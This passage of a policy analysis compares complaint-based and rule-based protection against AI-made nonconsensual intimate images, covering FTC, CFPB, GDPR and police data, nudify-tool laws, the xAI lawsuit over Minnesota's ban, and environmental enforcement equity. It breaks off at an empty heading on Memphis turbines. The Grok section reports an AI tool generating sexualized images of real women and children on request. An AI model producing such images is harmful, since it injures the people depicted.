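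Five months later, the FTC announced a campaign to encourage reports from low-income communities. Online complaints rose by 4 percent, which was not statistically significant. That figure reflects only the announcement's immediate effect, so it is weak evidence of what sustained work with local organizations could achieve.

These results suggest that a simpler request form would increase removals of intimate images without making protection much more equal. If a platform stops asking for a passport, that will help a woman who has the link and has decided to report it, but not one who never opens the form because she expects nobody to act or can't bear to describe the picture. A simpler form is still worth having, since it costs little and left no group in the FTC study worse off. But a regulator should not treat a rise in total requests as evidence that it has reached the people who were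 least likely to file one.

### What a complaint brings

People who do complain can also get different results. In *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, Haendler and Heimer (2021) found that complaints to the CFPB from low-income and African American ZIP codes were 30 percent less likely to end with the company paying money back. The two groups of ZIP codes they compared sent equal shares of the complaints, so complaint totals would not have revealed the difference.

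A later version, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), examines why. It covers nearly two million complaints, with an average payout of $1,470 for those that succeeded. Differences between companies explained little of the gap in outcomes. People with more income and education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and companies responded to these differences.

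The two versions differ on whether stricter supervision would help. In the first, the gap was small under the Obama administration and grew substantially under the Trump administration, which suggests that a more active agency protects poorer complainants. In the second, scrutiny by the CFPB increased payouts overall but benefited richer and better educated people most. The later version deserves more weight because it covers more years and directly examines the agency's reviews of company responses. Its finding also fits a simple explanation, which is that when a company starts taking complaints seriously, the well-documented ones are the easiest to grant.

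Yidan Sun, Daiqi He and Mayank Kejriwal analyzed 1.27 million CFPB complaints to see how often companies responded on time, The Washington Times (2026) reports. In 2022, the predicted rate was 99.4 percent for the general public and 99.1 percent for people who identified themselves as service members. These high and nearly equal rates don't show how often people got what they asked for, because a prompt refusal counts as a timely response. Similarly, a platform could answer every removal request within 48 hours and reject most of them.

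### Privacy law and class

Consumer agencies mostly deal with financial harm, while a fake nude is closer to an invasion of privacy. Legal scholars have argued that American privacy law also serves some people better than others, partly because of what it counts as a harm.

Law professor Michele Gilman argued in *The Class Differential in Privacy Law* (2012) that privacy law concentrates on a middle-class worry, the misuse of personal data after it is collected. For poor people, the collection itself is often harmful. A welfare applicant may have to answer questions about her sex life, and a low-wage worker may have to take a drug test. Both can find this humiliating even if the information never leaks.

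In *The Poverty of Privacy Rights* (2017), Khiara Bridges argues that poor mothers effectively have no privacy rights, and that this would be so even if they stopped receiving public assistance. Other scholars had described these mothers' rights as weak and easy for officials to override. Bridges attributes the lack of rights to a belief that poverty reflects bad character, which makes supervision of poor mothers seem justified.

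Both works mainly concern intrusions by the state and employers rather than by classmates or strangers, and neither is about AI images. They may still help explain why some victims don't report such images. A mother who has had caseworkers in her home might hesitate to show an official a sexual picture of herself, even a fake one, if she fears that someone will use it to question her fitness as a parent. A better complaint form would not remove this fear, and there are no figures on how often it keeps people from reporting.

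### Complaints under the GDPR

European law gives individuals stronger formal rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can complain to a national data protection authority about misuse of their personal data, and the authority must handle the complaint. A fabricated nude of an identifiable woman can count as personal data.

Few cases end in a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day*, an analysis by a European privacy campaign group, puts the average at 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023. The differences between countries are large, according to Decision Marketing's *Revealed*:

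| Authority | Share of cases that ended in a fine, 2018–23 |
|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% |
| Greece | 2.65% |
| Ireland | 0.26% |
| France | 0.10% |
| Netherlands | 0.03% |

These figures make enforcement look weaker than it is. Some complaints have no merit, and one fine can cover a practice that hundreds of people complained about. An authority can also order a company to delete data without fining it, which may be all the complainant wanted. Only 83 of the 259 corrective measures the French authority issued in 2025 were sanctions, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*, so a count limited to sanctions would have missed about two-thirds of the measures.

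Many complaints never reach a formal decision. In 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 83 percent of the cross-border complaints received by the Irish authority ended in an "amicable resolution", Agence Europe reports. Ireland matters because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. A settlement can be a good result for a woman who wants a picture removed quickly and quietly. But it sets no precedent for later victims, and European guidelines advise against settling cases that involve repeat offenders or large numbers of people.

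Total fines are an even worse guide to how many people the law helps. European authorities imposed about €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), but Ireland accounted for €531 million of that, almost all from one decision against TikTok.

Complaint numbers have become harder to interpret too. Many authorities received a record number in 2025, according to MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints*. "AI-driven" could mean that more people are complaining about AI or that AI is helping more people write complaints. In the second case, the total could rise without any increase in harm. Chatbots might also help people who find official forms difficult, although the first to use chatbots may be people who already complain.

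All of these figures describe countries and authorities rather than complainants, so they can't show whether a poor woman's complaint fares as well as a rich woman's. Haendler and Heimer could at least estimate that from ZIP codes.

### Reports to the police

Police figures suggest that reports of intimate image abuse often end without a charge, though outcomes differ a great deal between countries. The charity Refuge obtained data from 24 police forces in England and Wales, which had recorded nearly 14,000 intimate image offences between January 2019 and July 2022. About 4 percent had led to a charge or summons.

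This was partly because the law at the time required prosecutors to prove that the offender intended to cause distress, and did not cover an ordinary photo that someone had turned into a sexual one. Both rules have since changed, so the rate for recent cases may be higher. But the new laws don't help police who can't identify an anonymous account, or a victim who drops her complaint after months without news.

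South Korean police recorded 156 cases of sexual deepfakes in 2021 and 1,202 in 2024. The increase followed a national scandal over deepfakes shared in Telegram groups, many of them targeting schoolgirls and students. More people were probably making such images, but victims also had more reason to look for them and to expect the police to listen.

The police there identified a suspect in about half of deepfake cases between 2021 and 2023. After a long crackdown, they reported resolving about 77 percent of roughly 4,400 cases of online sexual violence in the year to October 2025. That category includes hidden cameras and child abuse material as well as deepfakes, and police count a case as resolved when they identify a suspect, not when they secure a conviction. The British figure counts charges, which come later in the process, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

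The Korean results still suggest that investigators can find many of these offenders when they make it a priority. It helps that about 80 percent of the deepfake suspects in 2024 were teenagers, since the police can find a victim's classmate much more easily than someone who runs an anonymous site abroad.

### From fraud to intimate images

The fraud results may not carry over to nonconsensual intimate images. Fraud victims can feel embarrassed too, but they rarely have to show an official a nude picture of themselves or worry that reporting will lead more people to see it. That fear depends on the person's situation and doesn't closely follow ZIP codes, so Raval's weights would be the wrong correction for complaints about these images.

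Even the direction of the racial gap could differ for NCII. A fraud complaint mostly benefits strangers, but a removal request can get the victim's own picture taken down. The gap might be smaller for NCII if people stay silent about fraud because they see little benefit for themselves, or larger if they expect officials to blame them or do nothing.

His method would also be harder to repeat. A fraudulent company's customer list is a list of its victims, but a nudify site's customers are the people who upload other people's photos, so its payment records identify offenders. A seized gallery that labels pictures with names would come closer to a list of victims, and the FTC could check how many of those people had ever complained. But most of them would be public figures, and investigators would have to decide whether to tell the others that the pictures exist.

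## Rules on the tools and sites that make the images

Rules on the tools and sites that make the images matter most to people who don't know that an image of them exists. Mallory Jones learned only after seven months that a man had turned her Instagram photos into deepfakes and posted them on several pornography sites under her name. Her account appears in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed to defend the state's new ban on nudify tools.

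The filing also describes a man who made sexual images of more than 80 women. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, told legislators that he was a close friend and had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify and notify the others. A rule that kept the tool from processing the photos would have protected all of them, including any who still don't know the images exist.

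### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to alter photos of women with prompts such as "put a bikini on her", and Grok posted the results in the comments, according to Ding and colleagues. A nudify site usually delivers an image to one customer, but Grok's images were public. A woman could find the picture under her own post, which probably helped journalists notice the problem quickly.

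Estimates of the scale vary. Ding and colleagues cite a rate of more than 6,700 images an hour. A study that campaigners submitted to Minnesota's legislature estimated that Grok made three million photorealistic sexualized images in the first 11 days of a new editing feature, or about 11,400 an hour. It estimated that these were about 65 percent of everything the feature produced and that 23,000 of them showed children. The two estimates probably cover different periods or kinds of image. "Sexualized" is broader than most legal definitions of "intimate", since it can include a woman in a bikini.

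On January 9, X limited the Grok chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still make such images through Grok's website, its mobile app and other parts of X. That month xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, also limited edits that put real people in revealing clothing and blocked some requests by location, according to *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026). In April, NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

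As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have published a final decision on the episode. Several people depicted in Grok images have sued xAI for damages, and legislators in Minnesota and the EU have passed bans on nudify tools.

### Which laws reach the companies

Ding and colleagues, who work at Brown University, read 63 laws from 44 states to see whom they bind. Nearly all target individuals who make, request or share the images. Only five, or 8 percent, explicitly mention technology companies, and even that number is generous. The California and New York laws concern removal from platforms and websites, and the Texas law mentions AI developers in order to exempt them. That leaves Tennessee and Arkansas as the only states in the review with duties for companies that make the tools. (Minnesota's governor signed its ban on May 7, 2026, the day the researchers last checked their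 list.)

The researchers also mapped the technologies that people use to make, find and pay for synthetic NCII. They sorted these technologies into 11 categories with five roles.

| Role | Technologies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training data, AI models, apps and sites | Nudify apps, Grok |
| Distribution | Public platforms and private channels | Sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes |
| Discovery | Forums, search engines, advertising, app stores | Apple's and Google's stores carried apps with 705 million downloads |
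| Infrastructure | Sites for sharing models, hosting and login services | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudify sites in one audit |
| Payment | Card companies and other processors | 47 state attorneys general asked them to stop serving sellers |

The last three rows matter most when an authority can't reach a site's operator. An anonymous nudify site is easy to replace, but it may depend on a hosting or card company with a known address and a legal department. In May 2025 MrDeepfakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, closed after a service provider stopped serving it. Few laws require such companies to act, so the attorneys general had to ask them to. But a broad duty to act could hurt adult performers who sell their own work, because a cautious card company might drop them too.

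Tennessee, Arkansas and Minnesota each regulate the tools or services that make the images. Tennessee makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce tools "designed for the purpose" of creating the forbidden material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of a tool that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make such material. Minnesota forbids the owner of a service to let anyone use it to nudify a picture. The table applies the three laws to four invented products.

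| Product | Tennessee | Arkansas | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nudify app with no users yet | Probably covered | Not covered | Probably not until it has a user, though advertising it is illegal |
| A general chatbot with weak safeguards | Probably not covered | Covered once someone misuses it | Covered once someone misuses it |
| A general chatbot with good safeguards that one user evades | Not covered | Probably not covered | Disputed |
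| A photo editor that takes skill to use | Not covered | Probably not covered | Exempt |

Tennessee's test fits apps that advertise undressing, but it probably would not have covered Grok, which xAI could describe as a general-purpose assistant. Arkansas's test fits Grok better, but the state can act only after someone has made an image. Texas punishes the person who makes the image and has an exemption for providers and developers of publicly accessible AI software. A public nudify site might try to claim that exemption, though legislators presumably had general-purpose products in mind.

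### Minnesota's ban

The Minnesota law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, covers a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original picture did not. Its list of intimate parts comes from the state's criminal code and includes the inner thigh and buttocks, so the law may cover some of the bikini pictures that other laws miss.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and the money would go to organizations that help crime victims. A person in a nudified image can also sue for punitive damages and up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish. She can sue in her own county even if the company is elsewhere.

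The ban exempts services that require "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in shaping the result. This protects ordinary photo editors. It may also protect people who distribute AI models that take some effort to run. Ding and colleagues conclude that the law does not cover the models themselves. But people can learn the necessary skills from others online. *It Takes a Forum* examined 4chan and Reddit posts from June to November 2025 and found that 56.3 percent of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator were linked to members who taught others.

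### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content, covers some consensual images, and makes companies responsible for what users create even if they have safeguards, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

*The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026), a Techdirt post, compares the nudification ban with Minnesota's older law against sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld the older law under strict scrutiny in 2020, relying on several limits, including its requirements that the image be shared intentionally and that the person depicted had not consented, and its seven exemptions for journalism, medicine, education and other uses. The nudification ban has none of these limits. An adult in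 Minnesota can't legally have a service make an AI nude of herself unless the work requires technical skill.

However, a consent exception would be hard to apply. The uploader is often not the person in the photo, and a man can tick a box to say that his colleague agreed. The service would have to check with her, which few nudify sites would do. A defense for companies with reasonable safeguards seems more workable, since it would address xAI's complaint about users who get around its filters while leaving companies that barely try liable.

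The state argues that any speech rights at stake belong to Grok's users rather than to xAI. It also points out that xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it. To win such a case, a company has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones. xAI accepts that the state has a compelling interest in blocking AI-made sexual images.

On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI's request to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. According to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), he wrote that xAI would have acted sooner "if xAI genuinely feared irreparable harm" and that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. MPR News (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later.

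On October 2 a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts normally consider whether the challenger is likely to win when weighing such requests, so the order is a bad sign for the state, but nobody outside the court knows which argument persuaded the judges.

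It is also unclear whether the order protects only xAI or everyone the law covers. News reports describe a pause of the whole law, but xAI had asked the lower court to block enforcement only against itself, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. If the appeals court granted only that, Minnesota could still enforce the law against other nudify services.

By then, xAI had already changed Grok because of the law. It told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, and that its moderation of image-editing prompts from the state had risen by more than 10 percent. Some of the extra blocked prompts may have been harmless. These controls depend on where the user is. They do nothing for a woman in Minneapolis if a man in Wisconsin uploads her photo, though they do make women in Wisconsin safer from users in Minnesota.

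### The European ban

EU negotiators agreed on their ban on May 7, 2026, the same day Minnesota's governor signed the state's ban. The EU ban became part of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). Companies then had about four months before the ban began to apply on December 2.

The ban covers child sexual abuse material and synthetic NCII, according to EUbusiness. It combines a purpose test similar to Tennessee's with a safeguards test similar to Arkansas's. Unlike Minnesota's ban, it allows intimate images of adults who consent.

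The ban on using a system to make such images applies to "deployers". That term may leave out many of the people who make them, because the AI Act excludes personal use from this ban, as it does from the rules on labels. A man who makes a fake nude of his neighbor at home may therefore break only his country's criminal law, and only if that law covers making such an image.

The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) lists several possible safeguards: filtering, training a model to refuse, software that checks requests and results, moderation of prompts, and review of finished images. Whether a safeguard is "reasonable" will depend on how authorities and courts apply the word. One that blocks "undress her" but not "show her in a transparent dress" may not qualify.

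Most of these measures work only while the company runs the model on its own computers. If it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, users can switch off the prompt filter and the output check. The effects of filtered training data and refusal training remain in the model, but users can partly undo them by training it further. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 such modified versions on model-sharing sites, most of them for making sexual content.

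The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so the ban applies to a free program built for nudifying. A model file on its own is a harder case, because the Act distinguishes a model from a complete AI system. Someone who uploads a file that adapts a model to one actress's face could argue that he has supplied only a component.

On paper, the ban covers foreign sites, because the Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company like xAI has to take that seriously, but an anonymous operator with no assets in Europe does not. Most of the leading nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban.

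### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

The best evidence on whether such pressure reduces the making of these images comes from two events in spring 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, left unnamed to avoid sending them visitors, using 48 weeks of data from November 2024 to September 2025.

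They needed to estimate how active the deepfake sections of these sites would have been without the two events. For each one, they built a comparison from other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that the mix closely followed the deepfake section before April 28. The estimated effect in any later week is then:

effect = actual posts − weighted average of posts in the comparison sections

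To check whether a gap might be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the events had targeted it. A deepfake section ranked first if it had departed from its earlier pattern more than any of the others.

| Section | Average change in posts per week | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
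| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 |

Posts rose clearly in three of the five sections and fell clearly in none. Website A also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected. The evidence for the 4chan increase is weaker than for the other two, since a section would rank first out of 10 by chance 10 percent of the time. 4chan had also been offline for 11 days just before the House vote.

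Some users surely moved to other sites, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude, but migration can't easily explain the size of the increase. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that number. Either MrDeepfakes had become much busier than its average before it closed, or something else was increasing activity.

Better and cheaper AI tools may explain the increase in deepfake posts in 2025. They would have increased posts with or without a new law, and a comparison with ordinary pornography can't remove their effect. Activity on Website A also began to rise in mid-March, before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a British compliance deadline on March 16. The study is good evidence that the two events did not cause a collapse, but weak evidence that they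 made things worse.

It also tested little enforcement. The data end nearly eight months before platforms had to remove images on request, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on the three sites. Users had heard about a law and lost one website, but most had no reason to think that anyone would pursue them. *It Takes a Forum* also found that, later in 2025, many forum members knew about the laws and were unconcerned.

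Action by a company that supplies the tools may do more. Civitai, a large site for sharing AI image models, banned models of real people in 2025, and *It Takes a Forum* reports a measurable effect. But according to Ding and colleagues, users had saved more than 5,000 of the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. Such a ban probably does more to stop newcomers who don't know where to look than experienced users who have saved copies.

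### The June 2026 seizures

The seizure of CFAKE and SOCFAKE in June 2026 was a stronger intervention than a new law with no visible enforcement. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), Italian police alerted the American authorities and shared evidence with France. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on June 10 and accused him of being a CFAKE administrator. U.S. investigators obtained warrants that redirected both domains to a law enforcement notice.

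French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, along with 200,000 user accounts. The American investigators had interviewed a victim in February, who said the images had harmed her psychologically.

ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) points out that the authorities used the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions, not its rules for platforms. They therefore did not have to wait for the site to ignore a removal request. But redirecting the domain does not delete copies that users have saved, and no study appears to have tracked where the users went. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed after a 2018 American law against sex trafficking, but research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that advertisements increased within months and that offshore sites drew more visitors.

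### Famous and private women

CFAKE mainly depicted famous women, including heads of state, royalty, legislators, journalists, athletes and entertainers. The site's terms included a reply to any celebrity who objected, saying that "practically every female celebrity in the world" was there too. MrDeepfakes was also best known for celebrities. Closing these two sites therefore gave the most help to women who were already easier to find and count.

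Most requests on 4chan seemed to concern private people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from its request board and classed 86 percent as requests for synthetic nonconsensual intimate images. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Prosecutors may choose these cases because they are easier to prove, not because they care more about famous women. A public gallery sorted by name gives them thousands of identifiable victims, a domain to seize and an administrator to look for. A 4chan thread may have no names and disappear within days, and a court would be much less willing to let the government seize all of 4chan because the site also hosts a great deal of lawful speech. Even if authorities choose cases only by what they can prove, celebrities will still benefit first.

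Action against nudify tools should help private women more than celebrities. San Francisco sued 16 undressing sites in 2024, and the FTC sent warning letters to similar services in May 2026. These tools need only one ordinary photo, so they work on a classmate as well as on a film star. For celebrities, forum users also have add-on files that adapt AI models to produce images of a specific person. *It Takes a Forum* found 156 of these files on 4chan, covering 141 famous women. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures, which are easy to collect for an actress but often harder for a private person. Protecting both groups would therefore require action against both the apps and the files.

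## Unequal enforcement and uniform standards: environmental law

A ban on nudify tools can protect women who never complain, but only if officials enforce it, and they may do so more firmly in some places than in others. Unequal enforcement has been a problem in environmental law for decades. Inspectors can visit a factory without waiting for a complaint, so researchers can compare how inspectors treat rich and poor areas.

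Environmental justice means that people of every race and income get fair treatment, and a real say, when governments make and enforce environmental laws. The movement became prominent in the early 1980s, after six weeks of protest against a toxic waste landfill in Warren County, North Carolina, where the residents were poor and Black. Police made more than 550 arrests. Most studies since then have found more hazardous sites near poor and minority communities, as Greife, Stretesky and colleagues report in *Corporate Environmental Crime and Environmental Justice* (2015). The evidence on whether the authorities also give these communities weaker protection is much less consistent than the evidence on exposure.

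### The dispute over penalties

In September 1992 the *National Law Journal*, a weekly for lawyers, reported that polluters paid smaller penalties in minority areas than in white ones. Its staff began with 1,214 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records of civil cases that ended between 1985 and March 1991. They ranked the ZIP codes of the polluting sites by the white share of the population and compared the average penalties in the top and bottom quarters. Then they did the same with household income.

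Penalties averaged about $153,000 in the whitest areas and $105,000 in those with the most minority residents. The averages were about $147,000 in the richest areas and $96,000 in the poorest, but in four of the six types of case the poorest areas had the higher penalties. The journal therefore attributed the disparity to race rather than income. Dozens of articles and books cited the study, and the EPA set up a committee to investigate.

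In *Rush to Judgment*, Atlas (2001) checked the EPA's database against court documents and concluded that the study was unreliable. The database repeated the full penalty for every site in a case. A company that broke the law at 30 sites and paid $100,000 would appear 30 times, each time with the full $100,000 penalty, and the journal seems to have counted such records as separate cases. The study's "minority" quarter included ZIP codes where only 21 percent of residents belonged to a minority. The study also did not account for the type of violation, although some types bring much larger penalties wherever they happen. The journal declined to help others replicate its findings, so nobody could tell how much these problems had affected them.

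Atlas then repeated the comparison with corrected data. He looked at the people within a mile of each site instead of everyone in its ZIP code, which typically covers 40 square miles.

| Quarter of areas | Average penalty, *National Law Journal* | Average penalty, Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Whitest | about $153,000 | $113,791 |
| Largest minority share | about $105,000 | $133,808 |
| Richest | about $147,000 | $82,816 |
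| Poorest | about $96,000 | $162,804 |

Both gaps reversed, but a few huge penalties can distort these averages too. Fifteen of the 586 cases accounted for 40 percent of all the penalty money. Six of those 15 were in the poorest quarter and one was in the richest. Without those seven cases, the $80,000 difference by income shrinks to less than $9,000.

When Atlas controlled for the type of violation, the year and other factors, penalties rose with the minority share of the population. He calculated that a $40,000 penalty in an all-white area would be about $59,000 in an area that was half minority and $88,000 in an all-minority one. That probably exaggerates the effect, because the calculation leaves out a term in his model that let the increase level off as the minority share grew, though the term was not statistically significant. The model also explained only 16 percent of the variation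 in penalties, and he had no data on how serious each violation was. His work is good evidence against the journal's claim but weak evidence that the EPA favored minority areas.

Political scientist Evan Ringquist had also found no discrimination against minorities, in a 1998 study of cases going back to 1974. Atlas criticized that study too, because it assumed that judges' backgrounds influenced penalties even though about 92 percent of the cases ended in settlements, which judges almost always approved unchanged.

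None of these studies could detect discrimination in the government's choice of cases, because they all began with cases it had already brought. Suppose that a white area and a minority area each have seven minor violations, which would bring penalties of $20,000 each, and three serious ones, which would bring $100,000 each. If the EPA sues over all 10 violations in the white area but only the three serious ones in the minority area, the average penalty is $44,000 in the white area and $100,000 in the minority area. The minority area seems better protected, even though seven of its violations brought no penalty.

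Later studies of fines have conflicting results. Greife and colleagues cite research that found lower fines for air polluters in minority areas of New Jersey, and for Texas oil refineries in mainly Hispanic and low-income areas. Their own study of 121 federal criminal cases from 2005 to 2010 found no link between fines and the race or poverty of nearby residents. Prosecutors usually save criminal charges for the worst offenses, so that result may not apply to routine enforcement.

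### Fewer inspections in poor counties

Most environmental enforcement happens long before a lawsuit. The EPA delegates much of it to the states, whose officials inspect sites, send notices of violation and impose sanctions. In *Inequities in Enforcement?*, Konisky (2009) examined these actions from 1985 to 2000 and found fewer in poor counties under all three laws he studied.

*Environmental Justice and Government Behavior* (Konisky and Schario 2008) gives the size of the effect for each law. The last column of the table applies these figures to two invented counties, identical except that one has a poverty rate 10 percentage points higher.

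| Law | Change in enforcement per extra point of poverty | Change per standard deviation of poverty | Actions in the poorer county for every 100 in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | −2.3% | −16.0% | 79 |
| Clean Water Act | −1.4% | −8.8% | 87 |
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (hazardous waste) | −5.4% | −34.0% | 57 |

(A standard deviation measures how much counties typically differ, and here it is about seven points of poverty.)

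Counties with higher median incomes also had more enforcement under the air and hazardous waste laws, though not under the water law. Once Konisky controlled for income, race made no significant difference, except that counties with more Hispanic residents had slightly less water enforcement, and that result was uncertain. These findings don't rule out racial bias, because race and poverty overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate, and because countywide figures don't show whether a Black neighborhood is neglected within a well-inspected county.

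The study accounted for the number of regulated sites in each county but not for how often they broke the law. Polluters in poor counties might face fewer sanctions because they commit fewer violations, though there is no obvious reason they would be so much more law-abiding. State officials might also hear less from poor residents, as the FTC does from fraud victims in Black and Hispanic areas, or worry more about jobs in poor counties.

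### Federal policy since 1994

In February 1994 President Bill Clinton ordered every federal agency to make environmental justice part of its mission. Konisky, in *The Limited Effects of Federal Environmental Justice Policy on State Enforcement*, tested whether federal measures of this period changed state enforcement. He compared the change in enforcement in poor and minority communities with the change elsewhere.

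After Clinton's order, Clean Air Act enforcement rose in communities with large Black populations but fell in those with large poor or Hispanic populations. Clean Water Act enforcement fell in poor and Black communities, and hazardous waste enforcement barely changed. One likely reason for the mixed results is that the order bound federal agencies, while state employees did much of the inspecting.

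President Trump revoked that order on January 21, 2025, and in March the EPA announced it would close its environmental justice offices. In April he told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which means harming one racial group more than others without intending to. The Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules that December.

Judging by Konisky's results, the loss of the 1994 order may have made little difference to routine state inspections. The retreat on civil rights could matter more, because a state can burden a Black neighborhood with pollution without anyone intending to discriminate. Residents have been unable to sue under federal disparate impact regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, so those rules protect residents only if an agency chooses to enforce them.

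### One limit for every area

Protection can become more equal even if officials keep treating areas unequally. A uniform standard sets the same limit everywhere, regardless of who lives there or whether anyone complains, so it requires the most improvement where conditions are worst.

In a hypothetical example, one area has 18 units of pollution and another has 13. A new law limits each area to 12, so the dirtier area has to cut six units and the cleaner area has to cut only one.

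| Situation | Dirtier area | Cleaner area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Both areas comply fully | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| The dirtier area makes half its required cut | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| The dirtier area makes one-sixth of its required cut | 17 | 12 | 5 |

In the third row, enforcement is plainly unequal, yet the gap still falls from 5 to 3. In general:

new gap = 5 − (6 × share of its cut that the dirtier area makes) + (1 × share of its cut that the cleaner area makes)

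If the cleaner area complies fully, the gap narrows as long as the dirtier area makes more than one-sixth of its required cut. The law would therefore widen the gap only if enforcement were extremely unequal.

This depends on where the limit is. A limit of 20 would change nothing, and a limit of 12 does nothing for people in an area at 11 whose neighbors live at 8. It also depends on having a fixed limit rather than a percentage cut. If both areas had to cut pollution by a third, they would end up at 12 and 8.7, which leaves a gap of 3.3 even with full compliance. (The percentage rule would still leave the air cleaner overall, so a smaller gap is not the only thing to want from a law.)

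### What the Clean Air Act did

The Clean Air Act's limits on fine particles worked much like this. Long exposure to these particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across, shortens people's lives. The EPA issued its first limits on them in 1997, but court challenges delayed the limits until April 2005. States then had to write a cleanup plan for every area above the limit. If a state failed to act, the EPA could withhold highway money or impose its own plan. It could also ban permits for large new polluters in areas above the limit.

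Currie, Voorheis and Walker (2020), in *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, combined satellite-based estimates of fine particles for each square kilometer with census records of where people lived. In 2000 the average Black American was exposed to 1.6 micrograms per cubic meter more of these particles than the average white American. By 2015 the gap had narrowed to 0.54 micrograms per cubic meter.

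Differences in income explained almost none of the gap in air pollution between Black and white Americans in any year. People moving explained only about 13 percent of the narrowing, and most of the rest came from cleaner air in the places where Black people already lived. The new limits applied to areas covering 250 counties in 20 states, and Black Americans were more likely to live in those areas. Within them, the air improved by about the same amount on average for Black and white residents. The limits therefore narrowed the national gap because of where they applied, without any special effort on behalf of Black residents.

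To estimate how much the limits contributed, the researchers calculated what the gap would have been without them. Between 2005 and 2015 it fell by 0.59, from 1.20 to 0.61 (these figures come from slightly different population data). Without the limits it would have fallen by only 0.23:

share due to the limits = (0.59 − 0.23) ÷ 0.59 = 61%

In the published version, Currie and colleagues (2023) credit the Act with over 60 percent of the narrowing since 2000. That seems too high if it refers to these limits alone. The gap had already fallen by about 0.4 before the limits took effect, so the same 0.36 would be only about a third of the total narrowing since 2000. Other parts of the Act, such as its rules on vehicle exhaust, may account for some of the rest.

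Exposure fell by a similar percentage for Black and white Americans, so the gap in micrograms shrank but the ratio between the two groups' exposure changed much less. The most heavily polluted places, such as California's San Joaquin Valley, seem to have benefited less from the limits than moderately polluted ones. White people also moved into some of the areas that had improved most, which undid part of the narrowing. A mortality study the researchers cite implies that a lasting drop of one microgram adds about 22 days to life expectancy.

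Konisky's findings are compatible with all this, since his data end in 2000 and he found that enforcement varied with poverty rather than race. The particle limits also left less to local inspectors, because a monitor reading above the limit started the process. But Currie and colleagues note that fewer than 20 percent of counties have an official monitor for fine particles. The EPA can include neighboring counties that contribute to a violation, but it may miss a polluted area that has no monitor nearby.

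### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

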